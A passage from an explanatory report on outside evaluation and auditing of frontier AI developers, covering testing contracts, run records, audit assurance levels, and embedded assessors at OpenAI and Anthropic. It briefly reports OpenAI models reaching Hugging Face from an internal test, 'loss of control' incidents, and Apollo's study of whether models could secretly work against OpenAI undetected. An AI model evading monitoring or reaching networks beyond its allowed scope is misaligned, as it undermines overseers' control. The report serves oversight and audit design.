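The American guidance does not specify which checks the developer makes and which the evaluator makes. Their contract can specify this, but outsiders seldom see these contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe them as individually negotiated and confidential.

### What a testing contract has to settle

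Companies have long hired specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. A commentary in SC Media lists the usual contract terms: targets, excluded systems, logins, conditions for stopping, and how long to keep evidence. These terms are written for a test environment that behaves as both sides expect. Irregular's environment did not, so a contract for testing AI models also needs terms that cover a faulty environment.

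| Term | What the contract should fix |
|---|---|
| Scope | The models, the targets and any use of the internet; who confirms that the prompt matches the network |
| Subcontractors | Every firm that can reach the model or its data; the developer's approval of new ones |
| Configuration records | The facts that the evaluator writes down for each run |
| Evidence | Who keeps transcripts and network logs, for how long, and who may see them |
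| Notification | Which events require a warning, and within how many hours |
| Liability | Who pays if a model harms an outsider or an intruder reaches the model |
| Later questions | The customer's right to learn whether a fault found afterwards affected its own runs |

An evaluator can pass its duties on to its suppliers by putting the same terms in their contracts, but delays add up along the chain. If each company has three days to warn its own customer, news of a breach three contracts away can take nine days to reach the developer. The contracts can avoid this by requiring each supplier to warn the developer directly. Contract terms also can't bind the makers of open-source software such as LiteLLM, so the developer needs a list of the software that handles its keys.

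According to the SC Media commentary, most contracts require a warning only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test. It proposes that the evaluator also warn a customer about a serious fault in any environment or shared service the customer's runs used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The warning would list the affected runs, the control that failed, any known outside connections and the evidence still missing.

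Confidentiality terms could make it harder for an evaluator to warn other developers about a fault. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's work on them and the contract itself are all confidential. An evaluator that finds a fault while testing such a model might need OpenAI's permission to show another developer the transcript. A contract can prevent this by letting the evaluator describe faults in its own environment to everyone who used it. The excerpts require assessors to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect information but set no deadline for reporting a breach, though the full contracts may.

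Liability is hard to divide because evaluators are much smaller than developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A fee of $500,000 would cover 1% of a $50 million loss. An evaluator liable for the whole loss might refuse to test the riskiest models, which most need outside testing. If it were liable for nothing, it would have less reason to spend money on security. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against a gap in which neither side is liable. Insurance could cover part of what the evaluator can't pay. The contract would normally divide the cost only between the evaluator and the developer, because an outsider whose system a model broke into would not have signed it.

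### A record that answers questions months later

The SC Media commentary also says what an evaluator should record for each run. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry for one run |
|---|---|
| Run and date | Run 412, 14 March, 09:10 to 21:40 |
| Environment version | Build 7.3 |
| Network access in effect | None; a program tried 40 outside addresses at 09:05 and reached none |
| Targets | Target list 12; staff checked the names against real domains on 13 March |
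| Model and safeguards | Early version B; cyber classifiers off |
| Sharing with other customers | Own machines; shared download service D2 |
| Evidence | Reference numbers of the transcript and the network log |

The network entry has to show what the machine could actually reach. If Irregular had copied this entry from Anthropic's prompt, it would have wrongly recorded that the machine could not reach the internet.

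Suppose the evaluator discovers in September that service D2 had an open internet connection from 1 March to 20 April. The customer has had 12,000 runs since January. According to the records, 3,000 of those runs used D2, including 1,800 between those dates. The evaluator searches the network logs of the 1,800 runs for outside connections, and people read the transcripts of any runs that made one. If another 600 runs have no record of which shared services they used, the evaluator has to treat them as possibly affected too, for a total of 2,400. Without such records, the evaluator would have to treat all 12,000 runs as possibly affected.

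With such records, Anthropic's July search could have selected runs by what their machines could reach instead of by what staff believed.

Reconstructing this information afterwards can be very hard. Logs expire, the people who ran the test may not manage the harness, and nobody may have noted which runs used a changed setting. If customers have a contractual right to an answer, the evaluator has a reason to keep good records from the start. According to the commentary, smaller customers will probably benefit most, because large laboratories can often get answers through existing relationships. Sending the customer a copy of the record after each run would also make it harder to alter later.

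OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up its harness for the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a guide does not replace a record of the actual setup, because an evaluator can misread the guide or change a setting later.

### Auditing the whole company

A developer can have good contracts for its tests and still be careless elsewhere. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. An audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

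They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a company may protect its public API well but store its weights insecurely. An auditor may also approve the main product without seeing a preview version that partners use, which has different safeguards.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 instead describe what an evaluator can see and do.

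| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access; logs, past incidents and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
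| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; any system, decision or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible, but that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels might cost several million a year.

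An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company says about itself, so it would probably not have uncovered a problem like the reported use of Mythos Preview. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the rule for contractors' accounts with the permissions those accounts actually have, if the sample included them.

### Who checks the auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for money may be reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people moving between auditors and developers wait before working on related audits. Audit firms would also limit their income from any one client. Other industries usually set the warning level at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but this may be impractical with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, because even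 an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may hope for another contract.

METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization accepts no payment for its evaluation work, although developers give it access to models and usage credits. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the developers' cooperation. Its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

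Brundage and colleagues propose checking the quality of audits with an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has overseen public companies' auditors since the Enron scandal. This new body would set standards, inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

The proposal's security measures include background checks, computers issued by the developer, work on its premises, and penalties for mishandling information. Several auditors could each see only part of the most sensitive material. The proposal gives less detail about checking an auditor's own computer systems, which are a target, as the two attacks on METR showed. An oversight body could make such checks a condition of accreditation. If the developer runs the checks instead, it could use security as an excuse to exclude an auditor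 it dislikes.

Some of the proposal's contributors stand to gain from more auditing. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors.

### The four assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded assessors work temporarily inside a developer and use some of its internal systems. The table summarises the November agreements, based on OpenAI's announcement as quoted by thezvi and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Checkpoints are intermediate versions of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results over others.

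| Assessor | Task | Internal resources | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Second assessment, of monitoring, planned but not fully agreed |
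| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internals to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own analysis software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

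OpenAI said it had developed security and confidentiality procedures with help from the assessors. The reported terms mostly restrict access to information and its publication. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical obstacles, security risks or intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

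Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

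The criticism is fair if the standard is Altman's promise. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's task is narrower than METR's own proposal. Goodfire's work is also closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main readers are the researchers whose models it examines. But these assessors can learn things that an evaluator with an API key could not, such as which behaviour OpenAI rewarded during training.

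As described, none of the four tasks covers contractors' logins or the networks of outside test companies, so even excellent assessments could miss another open connection like Irregular's.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

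Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly, but no longer has the veto it had over METR's review of the August risk report.

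UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. On paper, this is much closer to employee-level access than what OpenAI's agreements provide. But METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and, unlike evaluators in the middle tier, needs permission to publish.

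### Whether embedding makes a model safer

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises do not need to keep model keys or transcripts on their own networks. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

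Embedding also gives more people deep access. Suppose 200 employees have such access and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing control of it, for instance through a stolen login. The chance of at least one loss in a year is 18.1%. Adding six assessors with the same individual risk raises it to 18.6%, or to 22.9% if each assessor's risk is 1%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a few assessors add little risk if they follow rules as strict as those for employees.

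Assessors could also carry what they learn to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having laboratory employees observe the assessors and barring assessors from working inside two laboratories at once. The second measure seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would stop METR from assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups could replace METR.

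Observers may do more harm to independence, since employees are less likely to report a problem in front of a colleague. METR has asked for private interviews. thezvi also reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Others may now hesitate to speak, whether or not the dismissals were justified. If assessors use the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to see what they are investigating. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments to prevent this.

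A test on the developer's premises needs the same network restrictions as one run elsewhere, because placing assessors inside the laboratory does not contain the model being tested. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an internal test.

### Legal duties mostly fall on the developer

The European code of practice covers evaluators' security only by requiring developers to choose evaluators that have their own security procedures. If an evaluator's security is poor, the developer, not the evaluator, fails to meet the code, though the evaluator may lose the work.

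California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address information security, among other risks, according to Brundage and colleagues. But existing laws generally require developers only to have some safety and security policy, and they set few detailed standards. California's attorney general has also sued a developer, OpenAI, over what he calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, ITPro reports.

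California's AB 1405 is a bill that would create a state register of AI auditors. The register would show who does this work, but it would protect a model only if auditors had to meet security requirements and someone checked that they did.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised that their companies would work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, notes that the accord doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way to meet the commitment. For now, a developer that wants an evaluator to protect a model properly has to rely mainly on the contract between them.

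### What an audit finding proves, and for how long

An audit finding is evidence about the systems and records the auditor examined, as they were at the time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

Sampling limits what an auditor can conclude about a company's habits. Suppose a developer made 400 decisions about contractors' access and broke its own rules in 40 of them. An auditor who checks 20 at random still has about a 12% chance of finding no violation. A clean sample makes widespread rule-breaking unlikely, but it can't show that every decision followed the rules.

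Findings also go out of date. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and published a summary on 22 October. By then, OpenAI had expanded the system. It also said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the fixes.

If important changes happen at random, on average once every m months, the chance that none has happened after t months is e^(−t/m). This chance is 5% after three months for a system that changes once a month on average, and 78% after six months for a company rule that changes every two years on average. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing management practices once or twice a year, examining new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically.

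They also want each finding to include the conditions it depends on, and to expire when those conditions change. Records of individual runs make this practical for a test network. If an auditor has confirmed that build 7.3 has no route to the internet, that finding does not cover a run on build 7.4 until someone repeats the check.
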